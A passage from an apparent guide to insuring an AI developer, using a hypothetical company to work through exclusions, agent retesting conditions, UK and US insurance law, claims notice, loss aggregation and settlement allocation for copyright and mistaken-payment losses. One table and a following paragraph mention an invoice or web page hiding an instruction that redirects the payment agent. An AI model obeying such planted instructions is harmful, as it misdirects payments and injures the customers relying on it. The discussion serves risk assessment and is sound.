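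A duty to report changes should state what the insurer may do after a report. If the insurer can cancel the policy whenever it hears of a new model, Larkfield has a reason to report late. A fairer term gives the insurer ten days to ask for a test or propose a new price, and keeps the existing cover in force during that time. Software can also do the reporting. Trout and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and model suppliers could tell insurers which model version a customer uses and whether its safety filters are on. Larkfield runs its own model, so its release system could send the insurer the version number and a list of permissions.

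With a price incentive, Larkfield can decline the safeguard, pay more and remain insured. This approach suits safeguards that are useful but optional. If the insurer would not accept the risk without the safeguard, it should make the safeguard a duty.

### Dividing an uncertain loss

Some findings leave the underwriter with a risk that no duty can remove. For example, nobody has yet tested how the agent handles forged invoices. The insurer can still cover part of the loss, and the table shows how different terms would divide a $20m loss of this kind.

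| Term | Larkfield pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cover | $5m | $15m |
| A $5m limit for forged invoices | $15m | $5m |
| Larkfield bears 20% of the loss above its retention | $8m | $12m |
| No cover for forged invoices until the agent passes a test, which it has not yet done | $20m | $0 |

Paying a percentage of a loss gives Larkfield a reason to keep it from growing. Under ordinary cover, Larkfield pays nothing more as a loss grows from $5m to $30m, so it gains little by stopping the fraud on Monday instead of Wednesday. With a 20% share, each extra $1m of loss costs Larkfield $200,000.

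An exclusion that ends once somebody verifies a fact gives Larkfield a strong reason to get the test done. The policy must name the test, the pass mark and the person who decides. If the exclusion ends only when the insurer is "satisfied", the insurer can always ask for more.

A retroactive date excludes losses from acts before that date. Insurers often set it at the start of their own first policy, but a customer can often persuade them to move it back to when it had cover from another insurer, according to David Halbreich, a Reed Smith lawyer who represents policyholders, in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (September 2026). Since Larkfield doesn't know when it obtained the books, it should ask the insurer to waive the date for claims over the listed works.

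Halbreich also warns about claims that involve conduct both before and after the sale of a company. Suppose Larkfield copied a book in 2023 and its new owner trained on it again in 2028. The old policy may exclude any claim that involves conduct after the sale, while the new one excludes any claim that involves conduct before it. The buyer should get one of the two insurers to agree in writing to cover such claims.

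### Tracing the books

For the 20,000 works, the insurer could combine a continuing duty with limits that change as Larkfield learns more:

> Within 14 days of cover starting, Larkfield must move every copy of the listed works to a store that only two named people can open. It must not delete the files or train any model on them. Within 180 days, it must compare every file with the listed pirate-library catalogues, search the listed accounts and logs, and interview the listed staff. An examiner chosen by both parties then places each work in one of three groups: lawful source, unlawful source, or unknown source after a full search. The limit for claims over the listed works starts at $10m and rises to $25m for those with a lawful source. Both amounts are part of the policy's total limit of $25m. If Larkfield misses a step, it has 30 days from the insurer's notice to complete it. After that,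 the limit for works whose source it has not fully searched for is $5m until it completes the step. The insurer does not pay for claims over any new training on the listed works. A breach of this condition does not affect other cover.

As with a guarantee agreed before an audit, a bad result does not reduce the limit below $10m, so Larkfield has less reason to avoid checking. This protection ends at renewal unless the insurer agrees to a longer term.

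The draft still has several faults. Its deadline may be too short if the search leads to a close examination of every file, because that would take nearly ten people working full-time for 180 days. The condition should require close examination only of a sample and of any files that match a pirate catalogue.

"Lawful source" is also too vague. A receipt for a paper copy doesn't show where Larkfield got an electronic file of the same book. The examiner should look for a licence or download record that matches the file, or for evidence that Larkfield scanned the copy it bought.

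A single lawsuit may involve works from more than one group. Suppose Larkfield settles a claim over 10,000 works for $30m, and 6,000 of them had a lawful source. If the parties divide both the settlement and the $5m retention in proportion to the number of works in each group, the insurer owes $15m for those 6,000 and $10m for the other 4,000. If the insurer can apply the lower limit to the whole lawsuit, it owes only $10m in total. The condition should require this division. It should also fix each work's group on the date of the claim, so that neither side can rush or delay the examiner after an author sues.

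Quarantine prevents Larkfield from using the files again, but the current model has already been trained on them and can still reproduce passages. To reduce that risk, Larkfield would have to filter the model's output or retrain the model.

### Retesting the agent

Larkfield can finish tracing the books, but it has to keep testing the agent because the agent and the frauds both change. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating tests frequently, for example every quarter, with a chance to repair faults before the insurer raises the premium or declines to renew. A condition for Larkfield could read:

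> An independent tester on the agreed list must test the agent every three months and before Larkfield releases a new model version, adds a tool or permission, or raises a payment limit. The tester chooses 3,000 ordinary invoices and 200 forgeries that Larkfield has not seen. The agent passes if it causes no costly failure on the ordinary invoices and pays none of the forgeries. Within 24 hours of a failed test, Larkfield must start requiring a person's approval for every payment over $10,000 and every change of bank details. Larkfield then has 30 days to repair the agent and pass a new test. Cover continues during this time if the approvals are in place. A second tester on the list settles any dispute about the result within ten working days. If Larkfield misses a test, does not introduce the approvals or does not pass in time, the insurer does not pay for losses from payments that the agent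 then makes without a person's approval. Cover for such payments resumes when the agent passes. A breach of this condition does not affect other cover.

If the agent passed the test on forgeries, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it pays no more than 1.5% of similar forgeries. If customers received 1,000 of these a year, the agent would pay at most about 15. At $100,000 each, the total would be $1.5m, well within Larkfield's retention.

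If the rule required no failures among the 3,000 ordinary invoices, chance would often decide the result. The table compares three possible rules, assuming that a good agent causes a costly failure once in 10,000 runs and a bad one once in 1,000.

| Rule | Good agent passes one test | Good agent fails at least once in four tests | Bad agent passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 runs | 74% | 70% | 5% |
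| At most one failure in 3,000 runs | 96% | 14% | 20% |
| After a single failure, another 3,000 runs with none | 91% | 33% | 6% |

Under the draft, a good agent would probably fail at some point during the year. Allowing one failure would largely solve that problem but would let a bad agent pass one time in five. The third rule is the best compromise because it requires more testing only when the result is doubtful. Larkfield might still have to introduce approvals briefly when there is no real fault. Such a mistaken failure is tolerable if it leads to extra supervision, but ending the cover because of it would be unreasonable.

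The duty to test before every change could also make the agent less safe. If Larkfield discovers that fraudsters are exploiting a fault, it should not have to wait for 3,000 test runs before releasing the repair. The condition should allow an emergency repair that only removes a permission or adds a safeguard, provided the full test follows within a few days.

Results from successive quarters can be hard to compare. If the agent stays the same and passes four times, Larkfield has 12,000 clean runs and an upper limit of 0.025% on the failure rate. If Larkfield changes the model every quarter, it has four separate records of 3,000 runs. The forgeries must also change, or Larkfield could train the agent to recognise them. But a harder set may cause a failure even if the agent is no worse, so the tester should include some forgeries in every test whose difficulty stays the same from one test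 to the next.

### Precise duties and reasonable care

An insurer could replace the draft with one sentence: "Larkfield must take reasonable care to prevent mistaken payments." That wording would never go out of date, but Larkfield couldn't tell beforehand what the wording required. The wording also conflicts with liability insurance's purpose, which is largely to cover carelessness. In *Fraser v. Furman* (1967), the English Court of Appeal avoided this conflict by reading a duty to take reasonable precautions as a duty not to be reckless. On that reading, the sentence adds little protection for the insurer.

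The opposite mistake is to require a particular tool: "Larkfield must check every invoice with version 2.1 of the named fraud detector." Anyone can verify compliance. But if fraudsters learn to defeat version 2.1, Larkfield would breach the policy by replacing it with a better detector before the insurer agreed to the change.

Trout and colleagues describe the same dilemma for technical standards. A detailed standard needs revising as quickly as the technology changes, but one that refers to the "state-of-the-art" gives users and auditors little guidance. They prefer measuring results where possible, and compare this to asking how quickly a car stops instead of whether it has brakes. Larkfield's condition can set the result the agent must achieve and put the test methods in a schedule that the parties revise every quarter. The old schedule should apply until both sides accept the new one,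 because otherwise the insurer could raise the pass mark mid-policy.

### When application answers become conditions

Larkfield may also accept strict duties without noticing, because a policy can make the answers in an application part of the contract. Suppose its risk manager writes in January, "Staff confirm every change of bank details by phone." If the policy makes that sentence a continuing promise, a missed call in September could give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim, even though the answer was true when written.

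Halbreich told Help Net Security that, to prevent this, policyholders should add requirements about knowledge, intent and materiality, so that an innocent or trivial mistake has no effect. He said the policy should also limit the consequences of a false answer to the people responsible for it, or extend them to the company only if certain named people knew the answer was false. He would also have the policy bar the insurer from rescinding it over misstatements in the application.

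Halbreich also advises companies to narrow the answer itself. A risk manager can more easily say what procedures the company has than whether everyone follows them. Larkfield could write, "On January 10, our written procedure required staff to confirm every change by phone. The signatory knows of no exceptions in the past year, but has not checked every change." This answer is less reassuring, but the underwriter learns what Larkfield knows and can ask for a sample of call records.

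Halbreich would start collecting answers from each product team several months before renewal. He would also ask about products the teams expect to test or release during the next policy period, since these could make a correct answer out of date.

*Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health* is the best-known dispute over such a term in cyber insurance. In 2013, the records of about 32,500 patients of Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, became accessible on the internet. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a $4.125m settlement with patients, then sued in 2015 to recover the money. The policy excluded losses from a failure to maintain the security practices described in the application. Columbia alleged that Cottage had not maintained them and had answered some of the application's questions falsely. The judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether the exclusion applied, because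 the policy required the parties to try mediation first.

That exclusion would be dangerous for Larkfield because it gave the insured no time to repair a fault and covered every practice in the application. If Larkfield described 40 safeguards, the insurer could respond to a loss by searching all 40 for a lapse. Larkfield should agree to a short list of duties and have the policy state that nothing else in the application is a continuing promise.

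British insurers used to achieve a similar result with a "basis of contract" clause, which turned every application answer into a strict term. Get Indemnity's *The Insurance Act 2015*, a broker's guide, explains that insurers can no longer rely on such a clause. They can still write a condition about a particular safeguard.

### What happens after a breach

English law calls the strictest kind of insurance condition a warranty. Before 2015, a breach released the insurer from all later losses, even if the insured repaired it the next day. Gurses (2018) calls the results of the old rules "draconian". Section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015* suspends the cover instead. The insurer does not pay for a loss that happens, or results from something that happens, between the breach and its repair.

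Suppose Larkfield warrants in an English policy that the agent will pass a test by March 31, but it doesn't pass until May 15.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a forged invoice on March 10 | The insurer pays, because there was no breach yet |
| The agent pays one on April 20, and the customer notices in June | The insurer doesn't pay under section 10, because the mistake happened during the breach |
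| The agent pays one on June 3 | The insurer pays, because Larkfield has repaired the breach |
| An author sues in April over a book | The insurer pays, because of section 11 |

Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a missed deadline can count as remedied if the risk later becomes essentially the same as the parties first expected. The law firm CMS gives the example of a burglar alarm that the insured fits late, and a late test of the agent is similar. The rule is harder to apply to the books, because Larkfield copied them long before it missed any deadline for tracing them. The drafted condition avoids this problem by stating what happens to the limit.

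Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. An insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the insured shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. Missing a test of the agent could not have increased the risk of an author's claim, so Larkfield would win that argument easily.

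The payment on April 20 is harder to decide. Larkfield could argue that a test in March would have changed nothing, because the same agent passed in May without any changes. The insurer could reply that a March test with different forgeries might have exposed the fault. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* support the insurer, because under them it loses its defence only if the breach could have had no bearing on the risk of the loss.

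Section 11 does not apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole, and Gurses treats this classification as central to the debate. A term that limits the policy to an agent that pays invoices probably defines the whole risk. An insurer might also try to present the test as a definition by covering "only versions that have passed". Larkfield could answer that this wording still describes a safeguard against one kind of loss.

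The labels insurers give to policy terms also cause disputes. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that an insurer can refuse a claim if the insured breaches a *condition precedent*, a term the insured must meet before the insurer has to pay. If the insured breaches an ordinary condition, the insurer can only claim damages, which are usually small. An insurer can't turn every term into a condition precedent just by calling it one.

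The parties to a business policy can agree to harsher rules than sections 10 and 11 if the insurer makes those rules clear. American rules vary by state. In New York, for example, a breach of warranty generally defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of a covered loss. Larkfield should write the consequence of a breach into each condition instead of relying on whichever state's law applies.

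### Making safeguards pay

Larkfield can lose cover if it breaches a condition, but a lower premium gives it a more immediate reason to take care. Suppose a new safeguard costs $60,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of the $20m forgery loss from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $100,000 in losses a year, so Larkfield should buy it if uninsured. With the insurance, Larkfield bears only $5m of the loss, and the safeguard saves it an average of $25,000 a year. Larkfield then has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, which is a simple case of moral hazard.

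The insurer saves the other $75,000. If it keeps 35% of each premium for costs and profit, it can reduce the premium by about $115,000 and be no worse off. Larkfield then gains $140,000 in total for the $60,000 it spends on the safeguard. Even if the insurer passed on only half of the reduction, the safeguard would be worth buying.

Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. On the $608,000 premium for Larkfield's agent, a 40% difference would be worth about $243,000 and a 25% discount about $152,000. Both percentages are maximums, and neither measures how many accidents the safeguards prevented. To justify a 25% discount, a safeguard would have to cut the insurer's expected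 payments to Larkfield's customers by about $99,000 a year.

### Whether insurers make customers safer

Scholars disagree about how often insurance reduces harm overall, once they allow for moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the debate and applies it to the developers of the most capable AI systems. Trout wrote it alone, without funding from his employer, the AI insurer AIUC.

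Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for insurance as a form of regulation in 2012. They argued that insurers, like regulators, have to work out how harm happens and which precautions are worthwhile. Insurers can also refuse customers, set conditions, inspect their businesses, adjust their premiums and investigate their claims. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps the savings from any accident it prevents. Lower losses also let it offer cheaper cover and attract more customers.

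Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged this view in 2022. They pointed to insurers that failed to control moral hazard, set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Competition also weakens an insurer's incentive to invest in prevention. If Larkfield's insurer spends $200,000 helping to repair the agent, another insurer can offer the safer company a lower price at the next renewal. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to counting a retention as regulation, since the company is simply uninsured for that part of its losses. Trout replies that small retentions can still change behaviour considerably.

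The objection about hidden information is especially strong for the books. A liability insurer loses money when its customers have to pay claims, whether or not they did wrong, so it can save money either by preventing unlawful copying or by making it harder to prove. An insurer that thinks authors will never discover the source of Larkfield's files may not want Larkfield to trace them. Trout calls this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail, and thinks clearer and stricter liability would make real prevention more attractive. But stricter liability would not by itself help an author who cannot find out what a developer copied.

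His own answer depends on how badly people would manage the risk without insurance and whether insurers would do enough to improve on that. He finds the most potential for improvement in catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a company may underestimate them and may lack the money to pay for them. There is less potential in ordinary product failures. If Larkfield's agent keeps paying invoices twice, for example, customers will leave whether or not an insurer complains.

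Trout also thinks large policies lead to more prevention. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100m get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. With a $25m limit, Larkfield may get a standard form and little help.

He doubts that the market will produce effective insurance for the leading AI developers without government action. He criticises requiring every AI company to carry modest cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and learn about other risks only as claims came in. He would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least about $2bn of cover for named catastrophes, and forbid them from using their own captive insurers. Ideally the developers would form a mutual that invested in safety. If they did not, the government could make insurers cover them jointly. His argument draws on theory and other industries, and the proposal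 offers little help with copyright claims or ordinary payment errors.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites studies suggesting that insurance reduces severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes it worse. In a study of American drivers, those who accepted monitoring by their insurer were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer. The study separates the insurer's success in attracting careful drivers from its effect on how they drove.

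Trout and colleagues also describe a project that began in response to rising malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists in the 1970s. Insurers shared confidential claims, doctors used them to develop safer practices, and those who adopted the practices paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project probably helped, but other improvements in medicine over those years account for some of the decline.

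### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, because in both fields the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. Trout and colleagues compare the *loss ratios* of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. A loss ratio is the share of premiums an insurer spends on claims and, in this case, on defending them. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such differences, and that prevention and careful selection of customers also contributed.

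The gap is weak evidence of prevention, though they may be right, because an insurer can lower its loss ratio without preventing any attacks. If it collects $10m in premiums and pays $5m in claims, the ratio is 50%. Raising premiums to $12.5m for the same customers lowers the ratio to 40%, and so does excluding $1m of the claims. Choosing safer customers also lowers it, but the riskier ones then buy cover elsewhere and suffer the same attacks. Even Trout, writing alone, attributes cyber insurers' profits partly to exclusions and lower limits for catastrophes. He adds that little can be learned from market-wide results about how accurately insurers price individual customers.

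Luck can also produce a large gap. Suppose 20 insurers are equally good, and chance alone makes their annual loss ratios vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. The best five in a given year will beat the worst five by about 61 points on average. Seeing the same insurers near the top every year would be better evidence of skill, though pricing could still explain the pattern.

The wider gap in 2020 may also have a simple explanation. If every insurer's claims rose by 40% while premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would rise by 40%, and a gap of 53 points would grow to 74 without any insurer improving at prevention relative to its competitors.

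Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. These figures measure losses directly, so an insurer's prices cannot explain the difference. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously, and the figures come from a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells such insurance.

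An insurer of AI agents could collect better evidence from the start. It could choose half of its customers at random, offer them a discount for quarterly retesting, and compare the two groups' failures over the next year. It should count all failures, including those below the retention, because large claims would be too rare to compare. Because the offer was assigned at random, fewer failures in the group that received it would be evidence that the discount made agents safer.

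## Handling a claim that arises from a disclosed gap

Larkfield could meet every condition in its policy and still receive a letter from a publisher's lawyer. Suppose the policy runs for calendar year 2028 and the letter arrives on October 3. The publisher, which owns 100 of the 20,000 undocumented works, asks how Larkfield obtained them and tells Larkfield to keep the files, but doesn't ask for money.

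### Reporting the letter

Most policies define a claim as a written demand for money or another remedy, so the October letter probably isn't one. Larkfield should still report it as a *circumstance*, a fact that could lead to a claim, before the policy ends on December 31. If the publisher then demands $300,000 in February 2029, the demand counts as a 2028 claim rather than one that neither policy covers.

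Larkfield can't rely on the disclosures it attached to the policy. American courts have generally refused to treat facts in an insurance application as notice, because the applicant gave them to an underwriter for a different purpose. A notice also has to be specific. "Somebody may sue over our books" is usually too vague, but the October letter lets Larkfield name a claimant, the works and the conduct in question. Larkfield should describe the whole dataset in the same notice if it wants later claims by other rights-holders to count as 2028 claims too.

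When the publisher demands money, Larkfield should forward the demand to its insurer at once and admit nothing. Under a claims-made policy with a reporting deadline, Larkfield would usually lose cover for a claim it reported late, even if the delay didn't harm the insurer. Scott Seaman, a lawyer who represents insurers, told Law360 that notice and cooperation would be important in coverage disputes over addiction lawsuits. They are likely to matter as much for Larkfield's claim.

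### Who defends Larkfield, and who pays

The insurer will probably agree to defend Larkfield under a *reservation of rights*, a letter that lists the grounds on which it may later refuse to pay. Those grounds might include wilful infringement or a false disclosure. If the publisher's lawyers find a damaging message in an account that Larkfield had listed as unsearched, the disclosure was still accurate unless the head of data had read that message before the policy began.

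An insurer with a duty to defend usually chooses the lawyer. But reserving its right to deny coverage can create a conflict of interest, because the insurer may owe nothing if Larkfield's managers knew the books were pirated. A lawyer who depends on the insurer for future work should not control whether that fact comes out. In California, the insurer must then pay for independent counsel, but only at the rates it ordinarily pays for similar work. Larkfield should therefore get its copyright lawyers and their rates approved before it buys the policy.

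If the agent is still paying forged invoices when Larkfield discovers the fault, engineers have to isolate it or restore an earlier version within hours. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers approve specialist response firms in advance, as cyber insurers do, but they say this expertise is still at an early stage for AI. Larkfield's own engineers may be the only people able to do this work, so the policy should specify whether it pays for their time.

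Recent rulings should help a developer that needs an insurer to defend it. National Law Review's *How Insurance Fundamentals Drove a Coverage Win for Uber* (2026) describes a New York federal case in which an insurer had to defend Uber in 23 injury suits. The judge considered what the complaints alleged, not whether Uber would eventually be liable, and declined to look at outside evidence. Courts have also required insurers to defend copyright claims. *Insurer Must Defend Real Estate Firm Against Copyright Suit* (Patti, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts federal court ordered an insurer to defend a real estate company accused of infringing an architect's copyright. The insurer had relied on an exclusion for misappropriated property. Skidmore cites a May 2026 ruling by a Wisconsin bankruptcy court that a technology firm's professional liability insurer had to defend copyright claims.

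Larkfield also needs to know whether defence costs reduce the limit. Skidmore notes that they often do under E&O policies but typically don't under general liability policies. Suppose all 20,000 works are treated as one claim, which eventually costs $60m to settle and $6m to defend. If defence costs count towards both the retention and the limit, the insurer pays $25m and Larkfield pays $41m. If the insurer pays them separately, it pays $31m and Larkfield pays $35m.

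### When a slow fault becomes a claim

An agent's outputs can also deteriorate so gradually that nobody notices for months. Help Net Security asked Halbreich about a customer that discovers 18 months of such deterioration. He answered that the usual claims-made rule applies, subject to any retroactive date.

Suppose Larkfield's agent starts missing suppliers' discounts in January 2027 and costs customers $1m a month through June 2028. The customers demand $18m in August 2028, and the 2028 policy treats their demands as one claim. If the policy's retroactive date is January 1, 2027, the insurer pays $13m after the $5m retention. If the date is January 1, 2028, only the last $6m can count, so the insurer pays $1m. If the policy also excludes later errors related to earlier ones, the insurer pays nothing.

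An overlooked complaint can have the same result. If one customer had demanded a refund in November 2027, the insurer could treat that demand and the August demands as the same *related claim* and assign them all to 2027. Larkfield would then have cover only if it had reported the refund demand at the time. Its support staff therefore need to pass on any message that asks for money, even one sent as an ordinary support ticket.

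In a dispute of this kind, the online advertising company Ad.com sued a Travelers insurer in June 2026 for refusing to defend it against a trademark suit under a D&O policy, Bloomberg Law's *Travelers Unit Sued by Advertising Company Over Trademark Case* (2026) reports. The insurer says the trademark suit is related to a state case filed outside the policy period, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Insurer Says Related Dispute Bars Ad.com TM Suit Coverage*. National Law Review's *2025 Insurance Year in Review* calls related-claims disputes the most consequential D&O cases of 2025 and says their outcomes depended heavily on the facts.

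A sale of the company can leave the same fault uncovered by either the old policy or the new one, as Halbreich warned. Suppose a buyer acquires Larkfield on April 1, 2028, when the fault has run for 15 months and has three months left. Larkfield's old policy goes into *run-off*, so it still covers customers' claims, but only for conduct before the sale. If that policy and the buyer's new one both exclude claims for conduct that spans the sale, neither pays any of the $18m.

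Dividing the loss by date would not fully solve the problem. The old policy would pay $10m of the first $15m, and the new one would pay nothing towards the last $3m, because that is below its own $5m retention. If one policy covered the whole claim, it would pay the full $13m for the customers' loss. Any wording that assigns such claims to one policy should therefore specify a single retention.

### Proving where the books came from

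Larkfield and the publisher may need different records for acquisition and for training, because a court can treat the two separately, as the judge did in Bartz. The useful acquisition records are the ones Larkfield searched for before it bought the policy, such as receipts and download logs.

To show which books it used in training, Larkfield needs a *training manifest*, a list of the files that went into each version of the model. The manifest may show that the cleaning software removed 30 of the publisher's 100 books before training began. Larkfield would still have to answer for obtaining those 30, but not for training on them. Deletion records can show how long Larkfield kept each copy, and server records can show where it made the copies.

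Location matters because copyright law is national. Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI in Britain, but dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there. According to Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*, the court largely rejected the remaining claims in November 2025. The missing evidence helped Stability AI, but a developer shouldn't expect the same benefit in the country where it trained its model. If Larkfield deletes files after receiving the October letter, a US court may tell the jury to assume that the files were damaging to Larkfield's case.

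### Separating the model from its configuration

When the agent pays the wrong supplier, the fault may lie in the model, in Larkfield's instructions and software, or in how the customer set up the product. The following records help distinguish these causes.

| Record from the failed run | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether an investigator can rerun the same model |
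| Original invoice and full instructions | Whether someone told the agent to do the wrong thing, or hid an instruction in the invoice |
| Supplier records the agent looked up | Whether the customer's own data was wrong |
| Each call to the payment software, and the reply | Whether the agent gave a correct instruction that the software then mishandled |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether the customer had switched off a safeguard |

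If Larkfield deletes these logs after 90 days, it will have lost most of the evidence about a fault that takes 18 months to discover. Some evidence may be outside Larkfield's control from the start. Trout and colleagues give the example of a web page containing a hidden instruction that the page's owner later changes or removes. The agent should therefore save a copy of whatever it reads.

These records become essential if the policy excludes failures of an outside supplier's model. Insurers have good reason to exclude these failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses, as Trout and colleagues report, so one fault could cause claims under many policies. Suppose Larkfield had rented its model instead of training its own, and the agent had misread account numbers and sent $12m to strangers. The insurer would owe $7m if the fault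 was Larkfield's, but nothing if it was the supplier's.

Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the supplier's model alone, without Larkfield's instructions or software. An investigator should do this many times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the supplier's model alone misreads the number in 60 of 200 runs and the complete agent does so in 62, the error probably comes from the supplier's model. If the model alone misreads it only twice, the error more likely comes from something Larkfield added. The investigator should also check any data Larkfield used to retrain the model and find out whether Larkfield's instructions pushed the model to guess when it was unsure.

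None of this is possible if Larkfield didn't log the prompts or the supplier has withdrawn that version. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so without logs it may have to pay for a loss it meant to exclude. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable unless the insurer has required such records in advance. The insurer can protect itself by making logging a condition of cover, so that missing logs count against Larkfield instead.

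Logs can't settle every case, because the model and the configuration may both have contributed to the loss. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that an exclusion with the words "arising out of" may apply even when AI is not the only cause. An upstream exclusion worded this way could therefore remove the whole $12m from cover even if Larkfield's own instructions were mostly to blame. Larkfield should ask for an exclusion that applies only "to the extent that" the supplier's model caused the loss.

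Larkfield's lawyers may not want a thorough investigation. Trout and colleagues warn that companies and insurers sometimes bury technical findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim. Larkfield should agree early with its insurer on who will receive the report, since sharing it carelessly could make it available to the claimants.

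### Is one dataset one loss?

By the middle of 2029, 200 rights-holders have each claimed $300,000 for 100 works, for a total of $60m. How much the insurer pays depends on how many losses the claims count as under the policy. The table assumes that the full $25m limit applies to the year, that the policy has a $5m retention for each loss, and that the losses in each row are equal.

| How the policy groups the claims | Insurer pays | Larkfield pays |
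|---|---|---|
| One loss of $60m, because the works were in one dataset | $25m | $35m |
| Five losses of $12m, one for each website that supplied the files | $25m | $35m |
| Ten losses of $6m, one for each download | $10m | $50m |
| 200 losses of $300,000, one for each rights-holder | $0 | $60m |

If the source of the 20,000 works remained unknown, the tracing condition drafted for them would keep the limit at $10m. Larkfield would then pay $50m even if the claims counted as one loss.

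A developer with a small retention could want the opposite result. If the retention were $50,000 a loss and the policy paid at most $5m for any one loss, the insurer would owe $5m for a single loss. For 200 losses it would owe $250,000 each, which adds up to $50m, so it would pay its full annual limit of $25m. A similar question arose after the attacks on the World Trade Center, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two.

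Courts often look at whether losses share a time, a place and a cause, but Trout and colleagues think these tests translate poorly to digital risks. The 20,000 works sat in one dataset, yet Larkfield may have copied them over several years from different sites for different reasons. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies could state directly whether losses from one bad dataset count as one. Larkfield could propose this:

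> All claims that result from the insured obtaining, storing, copying or using the scheduled works are one claim, whoever makes them. All claims that result from one fault in the agent are one claim, even if the fault continues through several versions. Two failures result from one fault if the same correction would have prevented both. Switching off the agent or one of its functions does not count as a correction. If an independent engineer cannot identify the fault, failures of the same version on the same kind of invoice are one claim. Each claim has one retention.

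The last rule for the agent is arbitrary, but it can be applied when nobody can explain why the model failed. The wording still doesn't specify which year a claim belongs to, which can matter as much as the number of losses. If half the rights-holders claim in 2028 and half in 2029, and the policy treats them all as one 2028 claim, the insurer pays $25m. If each year's claims are a separate loss, each year's policy pays $25m of that year's $30m, and Larkfield pays $10m of the $60m total. An insurer is unlikely to agree to separate losses for a dataset it already knows about.

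### Settling, and what the insurer may refuse to pay

Larkfield normally needs the insurer's consent to settle. Some policies also contain a *hammer clause*, which limits what the insurer owes if the insured rejects a settlement the insurer recommends. If Larkfield turned down a $20m deal and later had to pay $60m, a strict hammer clause would limit the insurer's payment to $15m, the amount it would have owed on the deal. If the insurer unreasonably refuses a settlement within the policy limit, many US states make it responsible for the whole judgment. If the rights-holders offered to settle for $30m and the insurer refused, it could owe $55m instead of $25m.

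Suppose the parties agree on a deal that costs Larkfield $40m, including the work it must do on its model.

| Part of the cost | Amount | Likely position of the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for past copying | $24m | Covered |
| Larkfield's profits from using the books | $4m | Refuse, as restitution |
| Licences to keep using 12,000 works | $6m | Refuse, as an ordinary business cost |
| Deleting the other 8,000 works | $1m | Refuse, as the cost of obeying an order or agreement |
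| Retraining the model without them | $5m | Refuse, unless the policy covers product withdrawal |

On this view the insurer pays $19m after the retention, compared with $25m if the policy covered everything. Larkfield may be able to recover some of the retraining cost under an intellectual property policy. Skidmore notes that some of these policies pay for withdrawing a product after an infringement case.

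Licence fees are harder to classify than the table suggests. A fee for using the books next year is plainly a business cost, but courts often measure an author's loss from past copying by the licence fee the developer should have paid. An exclusion for all "unpaid licence fees" could also exclude much of the $24m, so Larkfield should limit the exclusion to fees for future use.

The insurer objects to paying restitution on the ground that a company should not keep a wrongful gain while its insurer repays it. New York's highest court considered the limits of this objection in *J.P. Morgan Securities Inc. v. Vigilant Insurance Co.* (2021). Bear Stearns, an investment bank that J.P. Morgan later bought, had settled accusations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it helped customers trade improperly in mutual funds. It agreed to pay a $90m penalty and $160m in *disgorgement*, a term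 that normally means giving up wrongful gains. J.P. Morgan sought cover for $140m of the disgorgement. Its insurers replied that the policy excluded penalties imposed by law.

The court held that the $140m was not a penalty. It reflected the customers' gains and investors' losses, not the bank's own profits, and was meant to compensate the investors. The decision helps Larkfield with any payment that reflects authors' losses, even if the settlement calls it disgorgement, but helps much less with the $4m that Larkfield itself gained. California courts also do not let insurance cover the return of money or property that the insured wrongfully acquired.

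Larkfield should agree with its insurer on how to divide the settlement before signing it, and keep the evidence behind each figure. If they can't agree, some US courts make the insurer pay the whole settlement except any amount that uncovered matters added to it. That rule could help Larkfield if the authors had alleged both careless and wilful copying of the same books and would have accepted the same sum for either allegation alone, but it would not help with the licences, which clearly added $6m.

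The insurer pays once Larkfield shows that it has paid the retention. If the rights-holders settle one at a time and their claims count as one loss, the first 100 settlements use up both the $5m retention and the $25m limit. Many policies end the duty to defend when the limit runs out. Larkfield would then have to pay the other 100 rights-holders, and its lawyers, from its own money. It should therefore try to settle with all 200 together.

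### Coverage lawsuits by December 2026

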